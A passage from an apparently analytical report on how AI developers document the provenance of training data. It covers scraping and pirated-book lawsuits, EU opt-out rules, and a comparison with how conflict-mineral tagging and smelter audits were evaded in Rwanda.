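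The customer's knowledge will matter for the conspiracy claim and perhaps for damages. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop. An email asking a vendor to "find a way round" a blocked site would be similarly damaging to a developer. A developer should use the purchase order to forbid bypassing blocks, and should name the sites it wants. It should also pass any complaint to the vendor immediately and record the vendor's response.

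### Why the rulings make a poor checklist

Simple compliance rules drawn from these cases, such as "public pages are fine" or "stay logged out", would already have failed people who relied on them. hiQ won an order in 2017, defended it on appeal twice and lost it in the summer of 2022, and a few months later a judge held that it had broken its contract. Perplexity was under an injunction in March 2026 and free of it by August. Staying logged out worked against Meta but is no defence to a section 1201 claim, because SearchGuard tests visitors who are not logged in. A model may still be in use when a court rules against the way its developer collected the training data.

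In most of the recent rulings, too, the judge assumed that the complaint was true and asked only whether the alleged facts would amount to a breach. Engelmayer did not decide whether Perplexity ran the queries, and Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether SerpApi did. The rulings show a developer which allegations were enough to let a lawsuit proceed, but not whether a practice is lawful. Those allegations are worth recording because the next plaintiff will make them too.

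A lawful collection method also does not establish a right to copy the content. Suppose a crawler visits a public page without logging in, obeys robots.txt and meets no barrier. If the page contains a novel that somebody posted without the author's permission, the collector has broken no rule described in this section, but the author can still sue over the copy.

### The collection log

In Law360's *The Future Of Gen AI Training Amid Reddit Data Scraping Suit* (2025), the lawyers Michael Hobbs and Di'Vennci Lucas advise AI companies to map every route by which data reaches them and create a "provenance ledger" for their training sets. The scraping appendix of the hedge funds' questionnaire covers a vendor's general practice, while a log has an entry for each page. The example below is a log entry for a newspaper article, with the case or rule that makes each item important.

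| Item | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 18 November 2026, 09:14 UTC | Terms and barriers change, and users delete posts |
| Address | The article's address, and the address the crawler took the text from | Reddit's posts allegedly came from Google's pages |
| Login state | Logged out; operator has no account | *Meta v. Bright Data*; *hiQ v. LinkedIn* |
| Terms | Saved copy; link at foot of page, nothing to click | *hiQ v. LinkedIn*; *X v. Bright Data* |
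| robots.txt | Saved copy; this crawler allowed | Not an access control in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, but relevant to opt-outs |
| Barriers met | None | *Google v. SerpApi*; *Reddit v. SerpApi* |
| Operator | Vendor, subcontractor, crawler's name as the site saw it, order number | *Reddit v. SerpApi*; *Amazon v. Perplexity*; hiQ's freelancers |

The log should give both the address where the text was published and the address where the collector got it, because text can reach a collector through an intermediary. If a post came from a Google results page, a log with only Reddit's address would hide the barrier at issue in the lawsuit. The entry for barriers should also record when the crawler met a bot test and stopped, since such records are good evidence that the developer applied its rule against bypassing barriers.

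Such a log is cheap to store. At 500 bytes an entry, three billion pages would take 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The collector needs to save each version of the terms and robots.txt only once, and every entry can point to the right copy.

A detailed log can give an opponent evidence because it records bad conduct as well as good, and this will worry some company lawyers. But websites keep their own records of visitors, and a defendant that has lost its records can make its position worse. The judge in hiQ's case ordered sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence, and hiQ faced a payment to LinkedIn and a jury instruction about the missing material.

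A developer that buys scraped data should ask for the crawl log along with the files and test it before paying. It can pick a few hundred entries marked "logged out" and open the addresses without an account. Some mismatches mean little because pages change, but if a site shows only a login screen, the developer should ask the vendor to explain. A log with no refusals is also suspicious. Any large crawl runs into bot tests and blocked pages, so either the crawler got past them all or somebody deleted the entries.

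## Pirated copies and opt-outs: when the source of a copy decides liability

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart in cases against AI developers that had downloaded pirated books and trained models on them. Both held that the training was fair use, but they disagreed about whether the downloading needed a separate justification, and so about how much a copy's source matters.

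### Four copies of one novel

Anthropic got its first books from pirate sites, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3 in early 2021, and that June he downloaded at least five million files from Library Genesis (LibGen), a much larger pirate library. In July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Judge William Alsup accepted, for the purposes of his ruling, that Anthropic knew all three collections were pirated.

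In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of print books, often second-hand, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic added the scans to the pirated files in a central library that it meant to keep permanently. Engineers picked subsets of the library for training.

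The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic held three pirated copies of Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*, from Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi, and a scan of a print copy it had bought, all with the same text.

Anthropic argued that it had used the books for a single purpose, training, and that this purpose excused every copy it made. Alsup instead applied the four fair use factors to each use separately.

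He held that the training copies were fair use. Anthropic had used the books to build something very different from a book, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users any infringing text. He also allowed the scans of purchased books, but on the narrower ground that each digital copy replaced a paper copy and nobody outside the company received it.

All four fair use factors weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic had kept books even after deciding never to train on them, hundreds of engineers could open them, and each copy replaced one the company could have bought. Alsup wrote that buying the same title later did not remove the liability, though it might affect the damages.

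Alsup also doubted that a developer could ever justify downloading a pirated copy of a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the copy immediately and then deleted it. He did not rest his ruling on that view, because Anthropic had kept its copies. The ruling therefore doesn't decide whether a developer that downloads, trains and deletes is liable, though his comments strongly suggest that it would be.

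Anthropic's record-keeping, or its reluctance to share the records, also hurt its case. The company resisted telling the authors which library copies it had reused and for what, and it handed over a spreadsheet showing the make-up of its training mixes, then took it back. Because a defendant has to prove fair use, Alsup held these gaps against Anthropic.

### What the $1.5 billion paid for

Alsup set a trial on the pirated copies for December 2025, but the two sides settled in August 2025. His successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before costs and lawyers' fees. By April 2026 rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the works.

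American copyright law lets a court award damages per work without proof of loss, usually at least $750 and at most $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the works on the list, damages would total between about $362 million and $72 billion. Some authors objected that the settlement was too small. Martínez-Olguín replied that their complaints were "not grounded in a realistic assessment" of a trial's risks and rewards, as Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports.

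Anthropic held more than seven million pirated files, but the class covered fewer than half a million works, partly because some files were duplicates and partly because of the eligibility rules. A book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Authors who never registered their books get nothing from the fund, even if Anthropic took copies.

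In the settlement, rights holders gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed works but did not grant a licence. They kept any claims about what its models produce and about anything the company does from 25 August 2025 onwards. Owners of 1,802 works opted out, and some authors and publishers have filed their own lawsuits.

### Kadrey v. Meta and the question still open

Meta had also tried to license books from publishers, but found it harder than expected and turned to pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, sued. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025, treating the downloading as part of the training. According to the US Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he considered Meta's use of pirate sites relevant to its good faith, but it didn't "move the needle".

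Chhabria cared more about market dilution, the risk that a model trained on novels will produce so many competing novels that the originals sell less, even without copying them. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument by comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria considered dilution highly relevant, but the plaintiffs had given him almost no evidence of it, so Meta won. He added in passing that training on copyrighted works will probably be illegal in most cases for this reason, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v Meta* (2025) reports. Other judges don't have to follow that remark, but plaintiffs' lawyers now know to bring evidence of dilution.

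Meta could still owe money because of where it got the books. It downloaded them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a program normally uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading the rest. The authors suing Meta say it thereby distributed pirated books, and that claim is still pending. Meta answers that the uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use. According to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, a Meta engineer wrote a script to stop uploads after a download had finished, but apparently not during it.

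In September 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to hand over the log of every command typed on the servers it used for these downloads. A month later he ordered it to name everyone who decided to download LibGen and another pirate library, Anna's Archive. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it has since deleted, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). A company can have to explain where files came from even after deleting them, and if it kept no record, it has to reconstruct the answer from old logs and its employees' memories.

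Neither June ruling binds other courts. The only appeal decision on AI training, in Thomson Reuters v. Ross, concerned a search tool that competed with its source. In 2026, the Kadrey plaintiffs asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, citing conflicting decisions (Law360, *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). A May 2025 Copyright Office report listed unlawful acquisition of the material among the considerations that affect fair use (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*). The courts had still not settled the matter in November 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*), when rights holders filed eight more AI copyright lawsuits (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*).

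Liability for using the same text can depend on how the developer got its copy, but only one trial judge has squarely held this, and the case settled before any appeal court could review the ruling. Because a pirated copy of *The Lost Night* reads the same as a purchased one, a developer needs a record attached to each copy showing where it came from. For a purchased book, that record should include the receipt.

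### Books3, handover by handover

Books3 passed from a pirate library to several large models. Somebody could have stopped it at almost every handover, usually within an hour.

The programmer Shawn Presser converted the contents of Bibliotik to plain text and published them in 2020. The collection later circulated labeled with an MIT license, although nobody could plausibly hold the rights to all of its nearly 200,000 books by thousands of authors. If a dataset hub had asked uploaders who granted the permission, they would have had no good answer.

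EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, then included Books3 in The Pile and named Bibliotik as the source in its paper on the collection. A developer that read the paper and looked up Bibliotik would have found a pirate site.

The filenames were nearly as revealing because, as Alsup noted, most identified the book inside. Looking up ten titles from Books3 would have been enough to find the problem. Random samples are poor at finding 250 poisoned documents in a web-scale collection, but they work very well when nearly every item has the same defect.

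At Anthropic, however, a more thorough check would have given the company no new information, because Mann knew the books were pirated when he downloaded them. The company later grew wary of training on pirated books "for legal reasons" but kept them anyway. It needed a rule that let somebody outside the research team refuse the download, and another that required deletion once the lawyers had doubts.

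Jewitt and colleagues list Claude, Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT, a finance model, among the models trained on the collection. Each model came with its own licence terms, so a company that built a product on one of them saw no mention of Bibliotik. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for rights holders, forced the withdrawal of Books3. A developer with an inventory of its datasets could then have searched it for Books3, including the copy inside The Pile, and left the books out of its next model.

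Jewitt and colleagues present Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement as the cost of this chain, but it covers only books in the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads, so payment also depended on which pirate library supplied the copy. Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* appears to fall outside the settlement because Anthropic's only pirated copy came from Books3, even though Johnson helped bring the case.

### The European rule

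In the European Union, a developer can rely on a 2019 copyright directive instead of arguing fair use. The directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns. Research organisations may mine works for scientific research even if the rights holder objects, but everyone else may mine works only if the rights holder hasn't opted out, as Constantin and colleagues explain.

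Both permissions cover only works that the miner can lawfully access, so a pirated book is excluded even if its rightsholder has not opted out. Commercial miners may also keep their copies only for as long as the mining requires, which would rule out a permanent general library.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court limited the permission further, ruling against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The court held that the permission for text and data mining covers the copying needed to assemble and analyse training data, but not song lyrics that a model has memorised and can reproduce. On that reasoning, a developer that respected every opt-out could still infringe copyright if its model reproduces copyrighted text it has memorised.

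### How a rights holder opts out, and what courts accept

For works on the internet, the directive requires a rights holder to reserve its rights "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The most common method is a robots.txt file, in which one line names a crawler such as OpenAI's GPTBot and another closes the whole site to it. A publisher can also use TDMRep, a signal that a website attaches to its pages to reserve mining rights, or a similar file called ai.txt. Many publishers just put a sentence in their terms of use. Constantin and colleagues find that these methods lack a common standard, which makes opt-outs hard to enforce, and that none of them lets an owner offer permission in return for payment.

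Courts have disagreed about whether an opt-out written in ordinary language counts as machine-readable. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes lists of image links with descriptions. In 2021 it downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website to check that the image matched its description. The agency's terms prohibited automated programs. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research permission, but it suggested that a plain-language opt-out could be machine-readable because software can now interpret such sentences.

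The Hamburg appeal court also ruled for LAION, in December 2025, but took a stricter view of the opt-out. It asked whether software could have recognised and acted on the agency's sentence at the time of the download in 2021, and Kneschke had not shown that it could. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

An opt-out in a robots.txt file can fail too. In October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court considered a claim by DPG Media, a newspaper publisher, against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service. DPG had blocked several AI crawlers by name, but HowardsHome's was not among them, and the court found no valid opt-out against it. A file that blocks only named crawlers gives little protection against those the publisher has never heard of.

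A developer would be unwise to rely on these defects. If its own models can read a page's terms and find a ban on AI training, it will struggle to argue that no machine could have understood them. Treating a plain-language refusal as valid is a small burden.

### What the code of practice asks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including honoring rightsholders' opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers a way to show they comply. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

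Signatories of the copyright chapter make five commitments. They write a copyright policy, put named people in charge of it and keep it up to date. When they crawl the web, they do not bypass technical barriers such as paywalls, and they exclude sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. They use crawlers that obey robots.txt, and follow other machine-readable opt-outs that are widely used or that a standards body has adopted. They take steps to stop their models from producing infringing copies. They give rights holders a contact point and a way to complain.

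The second commitment is the closest to a piracy check. Several European countries had already blocked LibGen when Meta downloaded from it, according to Constantin and colleagues, so a list of blocked sites would have included it. The list might well have missed Books3, which developers could download from ordinary hosts as part of The Pile. The crawling commitments apply only to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run for it. An earlier draft would have committed signatories to reasonable efforts to find out whether the makers of third-party datasets had followed robots.txt, but the final text dropped this. A signatory can therefore keep all its crawling commitments and still buy data from a vendor that ignores every opt-out.

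### Why each document needs a date

Suppose a newspaper opts out on 1 March 2025. A developer holds two identical copies of one article, one collected from the newspaper's site in February and the other in April. The first probably falls within the European permission and the second doesn't. If the developer keeps only one file and doesn't record when it was collected, it can't show which copy it trained on.

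The download date also affects what counts as an opt-out. In the LAION case, the Hamburg appeal court judged the sentence in the agency's terms by the technology of 2021. Someone who downloaded the same photograph today, from a page with the same terms, could easily lose.

The collection log entry for each document, with its date and saved opt-out signals, has to stay attached to that document. One date for the whole dataset isn't enough, because a collection published in 2025 may contain pages that crawlers gathered over ten years, and some of their owners will have opted out during that time.

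The law is less clear when a rights holder opts out after the developer has lawfully collected the work. The permission applies to copying, and a new training run makes new copies, so the rights holder can argue that the developer must check for opt-outs again before each run. The developer can reply that it is still carrying out the analysis it lawfully began. Until a court decides, a simple precaution is to check the current opt-outs of every site in the collection before each major training run and record the date of that check too.

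### Copies held by somebody else

Developers object that opt-outs can't work for copies on other people's servers. A newspaper's robots.txt file covers only the newspaper's own site, so it doesn't apply when a reader pastes an article into a forum or somebody includes it in a dataset. The forum may allow crawling, and the developer has no practical way of knowing that the newspaper opted out.

The objection is weaker for datasets than for stray copies. Common Crawl stores each page's address and collection time and archives the robots.txt files it fetched, so a developer can check the newspaper's signals for that day. If a vendor deletes the addresses, the developer can't make this check, but it can refuse to buy from that vendor.

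For pasted copies, standards bodies and rights holders propose attaching the opt-out to the work instead of the website. One method puts a notice in the file, but copying the text or taking a screenshot of a picture removes it. A more reliable method uses a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the content so that similar files get similar codes. The International Standard Content Code is one such system. A publisher enters its articles' codes in a public register, and the developer calculates the code of each document it holds and looks for close matches, which identifies the copy on the forum even though nobody labelled it.

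Fingerprinting misses translations and close paraphrases, and it is unreliable for very short texts. Someone also has to check that people own the works they register, or anyone could opt out all of Wikipedia. Small publishers may never register. But many developers already compare documents for similarity to remove duplicates, so they could check against a register mostly with software they have.

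## How conflict minerals are tagged and audited, and how the system was evaded

Attaching a record of origin to every item is still new in AI training, but it is routine in the trade in tin, tantalum and tungsten. Since about 2010, officials in central Africa have fastened numbered tags to bags of ore so that smelters and manufacturers can learn which mine a bag came from and whether an armed group profited from it. In June 2026, the campaign group Global Witness published evidence that smugglers had obtained these tags for ore from rebel-controlled mines.

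The ore was coltan, from which smelters extract tantalum for the capacitors in phones, laptops and cars. The mines around Rubaya, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. M23, a rebel group backed by the Rwandan army, captured them in April 2024, and UN experts estimated that it made about $800,000 a month by taxing the coltan. Global Witness warned in a press release that demand from AI and data centres could make matters worse (allAfrica, 2026).

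### Five steps for a company that buys ore

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed its due diligence guidance for minerals in 2010 with governments, companies and campaigners, including Global Witness. The guidance sets out five steps for buyers.

1. Set up management systems: a written policy, people in charge of it, and records of where each lot came from and who handled it.
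2. Identify and assess risks in the supply chain, such as ore from a district where militias operate, or a supplier that can't name its mines.
3. Respond to those risks. For many problems the buyer may keep buying while the supplier puts things right. If there is a reasonable risk that the supplier is linked to an armed group, the buyer should leave at once.
4. Have independent auditors check the due diligence at selected points in the chain, above all at the smelters.
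5. Report publicly every year on what the company did.

A company can complete the paperwork and still fail at the third step, as the location-data broker Gravy Analytics allegedly did in handling its suppliers' answers about consent.

The guidance doesn't tell companies to avoid war zones. If every buyer left the region, miners with no connection to an armed group would lose their income too. Somebody therefore has to tell acceptable ore from unacceptable, even when the two look much alike and come from neighbouring hills.

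### From a bag of ore to a phone maker's spreadsheet

The best-known attempt to do this is ITSCI, a scheme that the tin and tantalum industries set up. A government official fastens a uniquely numbered tag to a bag of ore and records it. ITSCI supplies the tags every two weeks, in quantities based on each mine's plausible output. Its staff log incidents, such as missing tags or a mine reporting more ore than its activity could explain, and ITSCI publishes summaries of them.

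Exporters in Rwanda usually sell the coltan to a trading company in a place such as the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong or Luxembourg, which sells it to a smelter. The supply chain narrows at the smelters, which mix ore from many places. Eight smelters processed most of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025: six in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand.

The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body, arranges independent audits of smelters. The auditors review a smelter's due diligence systems and a selection of its purchases. If the smelter buys from high-risk places, they also review its plausibility checks, which compare what a supplier sells with what its claimed source could have produced. The RMI publishes a list of the smelters that conform to its standard.

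Manufacturers identify the smelters in their supply chains with a spreadsheet, the RMI's Conflict Minerals Reporting Template. A phone maker sends it to its direct suppliers, who send it to theirs, until it reaches companies that buy from smelters. These companies fill in the smelters' names, and the lists go back to the phone maker, which merges them and compares them with the RMI's list. The phone maker then typically knows which smelters might have supplied it and which of those passed an audit. It doesn't know which smelter made the tantalum in a particular phone, or which mine the ore came from.

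A manufacturer's confidence therefore rests on the smelter's audit, and the audit rests partly on records that people made at the mine.

### What Global Witness found

Global Witness's *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) is based on a year of interviews with more than 70 people in governments, companies, universities and civil society. The investigators also compared customs and trade data from several sources to work out who had shipped coltan to whom. In two cases a researcher posed as a trader from Rubaya with coltan to sell.

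Seven companies had exported almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan, and the investigators concluded that at least five of them had bought smuggled ore from Rubaya. The evidence is uneven. Five traders said they had sold smuggled Rubaya coltan to African Panther Resources, and four said the same of Kanzamin, where an employee confirmed it. Two smugglers named Philbert Trading Minerals. The evidence against Boss Mining Solution came from one trader and a finding by UN experts. The case against Sunrise Metal Company rests mainly on its offer, made to undercover investigators, to buy the coltan and help get it across the border. The offer is damning, but it doesn't prove an earlier purchase, and elsewhere the report says only that Global Witness suspects Sunrise. It would be safer to say that at least four of the companies, and probably five, had bought smuggled ore.

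African Panther Resources had denied similar allegations in 2025. The owner of Boss Mining Solution told Reuters that his company had "never been involved in purchasing coltan from Rubaya", according to *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*. Kanzamin, Philbert and Sunrise did not answer Global Witness's questions.

Four traders described how the ore got its tags. One said that the exporting company in Kigali, Rwanda, attached them to coltan from Masisi, the DRC territory that includes Rubaya, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". In at least two cases the buyers had attached the tags themselves, which is the job of Rwandan officials. Another smuggler said he could phone the mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. A trader said he received his at Kibumba, on the Congolese side of the border, so the bags were already tagged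 when they went to Kigali.

The tags in these accounts were genuine, so the records would have been in order from the time of tagging. A numbered tag shows when a bag entered the system and under which mine's name, but it can't show where the minerals came from before they were tagged, which is what a smuggler needs to hide.

### Audits that could not confirm origin

All eight smelters passed RMI assessments in 2024 and 2025, and seven of the assessments covered at least part of the period in which M23 held Rubaya. Global Witness believes at least four of the eight had probably processed Rubaya coltan. It also found that audit reports on two Chinese smelters indicated no purchases from high-risk areas, although trade data showed them buying Rwandan coltan in the period under review.

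An auditor who visits one smelter sees only what that smelter bought. Suppose a Rwandan mine can produce 5 tonnes a month and its owner sells 4 tonnes a month under the mine's name to each of three smelters. Each auditor compares 4 tonnes with the mine's capacity of 5 and sees no problem, although the mine has apparently sold 12. The auditors would have to pool their figures to notice, but smelters and auditors usually don't know who else buys from the same mine. Chemical analysis can help determine where ore came from, but Rwanda has refused to apply the method.

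The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) disputed the findings on the day they came out. Its *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026) argues that isolated shipping data "cannot reliably indicate the origin of material" or when it was mined. The RMI's own assessments follow hundreds or thousands of transactions from mine to smelter, depending on the facility. It told Global Witness that coltan can sit in storage for a long time, in at least one case for more than 12 months, so a shipment in 2024 or 2025 may contain ore mined before the escalation, or may not come up for review until 2026. It declined to identify the shipment, citing confidentiality, but said it had begun to discuss adding analysis of broader trade data to its work.

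The RMI is right about shipping data, since a customs record shows that a container left Dar es Salaam for China but not which hill the ore came from. Global Witness fills the gap with traders' statements, but these concern sales to exporters, so they cannot show that any particular drum at a smelter held coltan from Rubaya. Because the ore is mixed, the auditors cannot disprove Global Witness's case either. The storage argument explains less than it seems to, because several traders described sales made during the M23 occupation, some of them in 2025.

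Part of the disagreement is about what passing an RMI audit means. The RMI's standard for tin and tantalum includes a disclaimer that an audit doesn't establish that a smelter's material is conflict-free, and the RMI says it has worked to make these limits clear to its members. Some companies read more into a pass. Samsung told Global Witness that it had reviewed its dealings with a Chinese smelter and had no concerns, and cited the smelter's RMI audit. Ulba, the Kazakh smelter, took its place on the list as a sign that its due diligence was working properly.

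The European Commission also gave the audits more weight in October 2025, when it recognised them under the EU's conflict minerals regulation. Importers can now show more easily that they have met their duties, though they remain responsible for their own compliance, according to the Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RMI RMAP is First Scheme Recognized by European Commission*. In February 2025 the Initiative had written that responsible sourcing from eastern DRC and neighbouring countries, including Rwanda, had become "extremely challenging" (*RMI Statement on Conflict in Eastern DRC*, 2025). Apple responded to the fighting by telling its suppliers to have their smelters suspend purchases from the DRC and Rwanda, because it was concerned that certification schemes could no longer do the required due diligence.

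### ITSCI's defence and the UN's evidence

In a response two days after the report appeared, ITSCI (2026) argues that it supplies tags and information about risks but doesn't certify minerals, and that companies that use the tags and information remain responsible for their own decisions. It says it does not give officials unlimited tags, though it has heard that tags from other schemes may be available without limit. It counted 184 incidents in 2025 involving implausible production or misuse of tags, 44 of them in the most serious category. Global Witness gives 70 for the same year, citing a January 2026 letter from ITSCI, and neither organisation explains the difference.

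ITSCI also objects to the quality of the evidence. It says Global Witness identified no specific shipment that financed the conflict and relied on its own 2022 investigation, which drew partly on information from the early 2010s. This is fair for some of the background, but less so for the exporters' purchases, where the main evidence is recent interviews. ITSCI also accuses Global Witness of calling for a boycott of Rwanda, which it says would go against the OECD guidance and punish honest miners. Global Witness's recommendation exempts buyers who directly check the origin and grade of the coltan before export, but few buyers could do that at present, so in practice the exception does little to narrow the disagreement.

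The strongest argument in ITSCI's defence is that the growth in Rwanda's coltan exports in 2025 happened outside its system. Official exports rose to about 2,743 tonnes that year, while the coltan ITSCI tagged in Rwanda fell by 13% to 2,038 tonnes. In 2024, however, ITSCI tagged 2,354 tonnes, equal to nearly 99% of official exports of 2,384 tonnes. If smuggled coltan left Rwanda through official channels in the eight months of 2024 after M23 took the mines, nearly all of it carried ITSCI tags.

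It is disputed whether the coltan left through official channels. UN experts estimated that more than 120 tonnes a month entered Rwanda from Rubaya between May and October 2024. ITSCI questions this figure because the amount it tagged rose by only about 300 tonnes that year. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already high before the takeover, and suspects that some of the coltan also left Rwanda illegally.

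The UN Security Council's Group of Experts on the DRC, which investigates breaches of sanctions, supports the broad account. Its 2025 report said traders "mixed" smuggled minerals "with local production, effectively laundering them into the downstream supply chain", as quoted in Engineering News' *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says*. The experts said this seriously threatened the credibility of traceability. They reported 195 tonnes crossing the border in the last week of March 2025 alone, and named Boss Mining as a buyer. The confirmation is only partly independent, since Global Witness takes its smuggling volumes from the UN, but the UN reported Boss Mining's purchases first and Global Witness later found its own trader.

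In a statement on the UN experts' report of June 2026, ITSCI wrote that its own risk information appeared consistent with an increase in mineral fraud into Rwanda in 2025. The remaining dispute is mostly over how much of the smuggled ore received each scheme's tags.

### Suspended by one scheme, accepted by another

Since 2024 ITSCI has suspended or expelled six coltan exporters, and two of them soon came back. Better Mining, a rival scheme run by the consultancy SLR, expanded in Rwanda in 2025.

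| Exporter | What ITSCI did | What happened around it |
|---|---|---|
| African Panther Resources | Suspended it in March 2025 | ITSCI lifted the suspension three months later |
| Sunrise Metal Company | Suspended it in April 2025 | Sunrise applied to Better Mining; a new exporter with the same address began supplying three of its customers |
| Space Mining | Suspended it in October 2025 | It had worked with Better Mining since March |
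| Philbert Trading Minerals | Suspended it in November 2025 | It joined Better Mining the same month |
| Kanzamin | Logged a series of incidents, one at the highest level, but did not suspend it | It stopped exporting at the end of 2024 and resumed in July 2025 |

The new exporter in Sunrise's row is Better Off Equipment & Solutions. It began shipping just as Sunrise stopped, and started working with Better Mining that April. Global Witness infers that Better Off took over Sunrise's business. Neither company commented.

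Better Mining denies having tagged any coltan from the conflict. It told Global Witness that it screens companies before accepting them, monitors sites, controls how tags are issued, identifies risks and undergoes third-party audits. It also said that Global Witness had produced no evidence of such coltan in its system, and asked for more detailed data. It had made no decision on Sunrise and had issued no tags for it. The evidence against Better Mining is weaker than the evidence against ITSCI. It consists of statements by traders that they had sold to Space Mining and Philbert while Better Mining was working with those exporters, but a sale to an exporter doesn't establish which scheme's tag went on the bag.

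Space Mining belonged to both schemes for about seven months. A company in that position could split its ore between two sets of tags, and neither scheme would see the total. Because of this risk, ITSCI withheld tags in 2025 from several mining companies that were using more than one service until they agreed to controls. It says that this contributed to the fall in its recorded tonnage. ITSCI, the stricter scheme, therefore lost business, and the companies it had suspended could apply to Better Mining, which doesn't publish its membership. Better Mining may have had good reasons for accepting them, but outsiders can't find out.

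Global Witness acknowledges that a second scheme could just as well raise standards. For that to happen, each scheme would have to publish its refusals and suspensions, and ask new applicants whether they had been refused or suspended before.

### Who pays, who governs and who can look

Companies that trade and smelt these minerals helped design, finance and run the systems that check them. Traxys, a Luxembourg metals trader, was involved in creating ITSCI with two large smelters. It was almost the only buyer of African Panther's coltan until March 2025. After ITSCI suspended African Panther, Traxys began buying from two exporters that were new to the trade. Traxys strongly denies buying conflict coltan, and says it had signed with both exporters before the suspension and stopped sourcing tantalum from Rwanda in May 2025.

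ITSCI responded to such concerns by becoming a separate legal entity, a not-for-profit that took over the scheme on 1 May 2026. Independent assessments in 2018 and 2023 had made recommendations that supported the move, and ITSCI (2025) listed stronger governance and oversight by a new board among its reasons. ITSCI complains that Global Witness ignored the change. The trade will presumably still pay for the scheme. Industry funding gives every scheme a reason to hesitate before turning a customer away, though it doesn't make a certifier dishonest, and ITSCI suspended several paying participants.

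The RMI, which audits smelters, and ITSCI, the main scheme for tagging ore, are also in dispute. In July 2024 the RMI paused the process of recognising ITSCI because ITSCI had not met the terms, according to Metalnomist's *ITSCI calls on RMI to clarify* (2024). ITSCI says it had already paused the process itself in December 2023, and that the RMI is now ending such recognition altogether.

Secrecy makes all of this hard to check. Better Mining publishes neither its members nor the risks it has identified. ITSCI publishes its members and its incidents, and Global Witness relied heavily on both, so the more open scheme attracted more criticism. ITSCI reasonably complains about this, but it refused to release production figures for each mine and sales by each supplier, citing confidentiality, which the OECD guidance protects.

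In April 2026 nine non-governmental organisations asked the RMI to consider requiring more disclosure. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Responsible Minerals Initiative Re. Advancing Transparency* (2026) points out that the London gold market now makes refiners name their suppliers in high-risk locations. It adds that trade databases already reveal so much that publishing names is unlikely to hurt any company's competitive position. Full publication might not be necessary, because a body that received every smelter's purchase records in confidence could add them up for each mine and report only the totals that exceed what the mine could have produced.

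### Tags for data

The data trade's closest equivalent to the tag on a bag of minerals is a provenance metadata standard, an agreed set of fields that accompanies a dataset. In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, published its Data Provenance Standards. The fields cover where a dataset came from, how and when it was produced, and what a buyer may do with it, including the licence and the location of any consent documents.

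A standard like this is useful because it makes missing information visible. A developer's software can reject a delivery with an empty licence field before anyone trains on the data, and a broker that passes the data on has a fixed place to record what its supplier said. A compulsory licence field would have exposed every unlicensed dataset that Jewitt and colleagues found on Hugging Face.

It might also have filled many of the gaps with guesses, as the habit of permissive labelling suggests. Books3 had an MIT label, so its licence field would have been complete. If a columnist's newspaper never gave an aggregator the right to license her work for training, the aggregator could still truthfully enter its own name, the date and the format, then falsely enter "model training permitted". Smuggled coltan arrives in Kigali in much the same way, with one false entry among many true ones.

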